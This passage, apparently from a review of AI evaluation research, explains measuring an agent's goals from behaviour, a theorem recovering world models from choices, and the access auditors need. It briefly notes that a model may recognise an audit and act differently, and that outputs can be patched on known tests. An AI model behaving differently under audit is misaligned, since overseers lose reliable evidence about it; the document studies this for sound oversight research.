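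To calculate the score, the analyst must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a log alone isn't enough. The analyst must also choose which outcomes to measure. The score may be misleadingly low if the agent's goal involves an unmeasured outcome, and any deterministic agent gets the maximum score if its own actions are used as the outcome.

The score also applies only to the situations in which the analyst measured it. For example, the agent that followed the floor learned to do so in mazes where the floor always matched a pill's location. If we treat its turn as a single decision, its behaviour in such mazes scores about 0.93 bits for the goal of reaching the pill. When the experimenters placed the pill independently of the floor, the agent reached it about half the time, and the score fell to almost zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could help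 distinguish true goals from ones that merely predict behaviour well in familiar situations, but they leave this for later work.

### Recovering a model of the world from choices

An agent's choices can also reveal what information its policy contains about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can set a sufficiently capable agent a wide range of goals can work out from its choices the probabilities with which actions change the environment.

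Suppose a lever opens a door with some probability p that the analyst doesn't know. The analyst offers the agent a choice between two first moves. Moving left succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 50 pulls, and moving right succeeds if it opens more than k times. For p = 0.3, the best first move is right up to k = 14 and left from k = 15. The analyst repeats the question with different values of k, finds the point where the agent switches, and estimates p as 15/50, without the agent having to state a probability.

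The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the rules don't change over time. The agent must see the whole state and have a deterministic policy. For every goal with up to n successive parts, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

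In the lever example, each pull adds two parts to the goal and the first move adds one, so the goal has n = 101 parts. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that can handle longer goals lets us recover a more accurate model from its behaviour, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

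One experiment tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies, provided that δ is less than one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose its first move by tossing a coin and then acted optimally would always achieve at least half the best success rate, without revealing anything. The extension also covers agents that can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals refer to the real state of the world, and after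 the first move the agent can succeed by acting at random for as long as it takes. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a model of the world, but they say this does not prove that the agent uses one to plan. Their procedure for recovering the model uses only the policy, so it gives the same answer for any two agents with the same policy, even if their internal computations differ. The recovered model also does not settle every causal question. For example, it can show that a lamp lights up at the same moment as a door unlocks without showing which of the two causes the other.

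### Access for audits

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than inputs and outputs, and compare a black-box audit to evaluating software without reading or modifying its source code. An auditor who can only send queries can't study the parts of a system separately. If an agent never sends private data, the model may be refusing, or a filter may be blocking its output. The difference matters if someone later runs the model without the filter. A developer who knows the tests could also correct the system's outputs on them without fixing its faulty reasoning.

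With access to the internals, auditors can use gradients to search for rare failures, edit internal values, and retrain the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about a system's development, such as its training data. This information would have helped with the agent that followed the floor, because an analyst who knew that the floor and the pill had always matched in training would have known to test them separately.

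*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that an audit requires at least black-box access, because this provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that such access isn't enough. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because a model may recognise an audit and act differently.

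Full access to a network doesn't guarantee an explanation either. The maze researchers could inspect and edit every part of a network with 3.5 million parameters, tiny compared with language models, and still didn't find everything that made the mouse seek cheese. MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reverse-engineering a network might identify its goals more robustly than their own measure, but that behavioural methods seemed more tractable for now. The two kinds of method also depend on each other. The maze researchers found the eleven channels by moving the cheese, an ordinary change to the input, and watching what changed inside the network.
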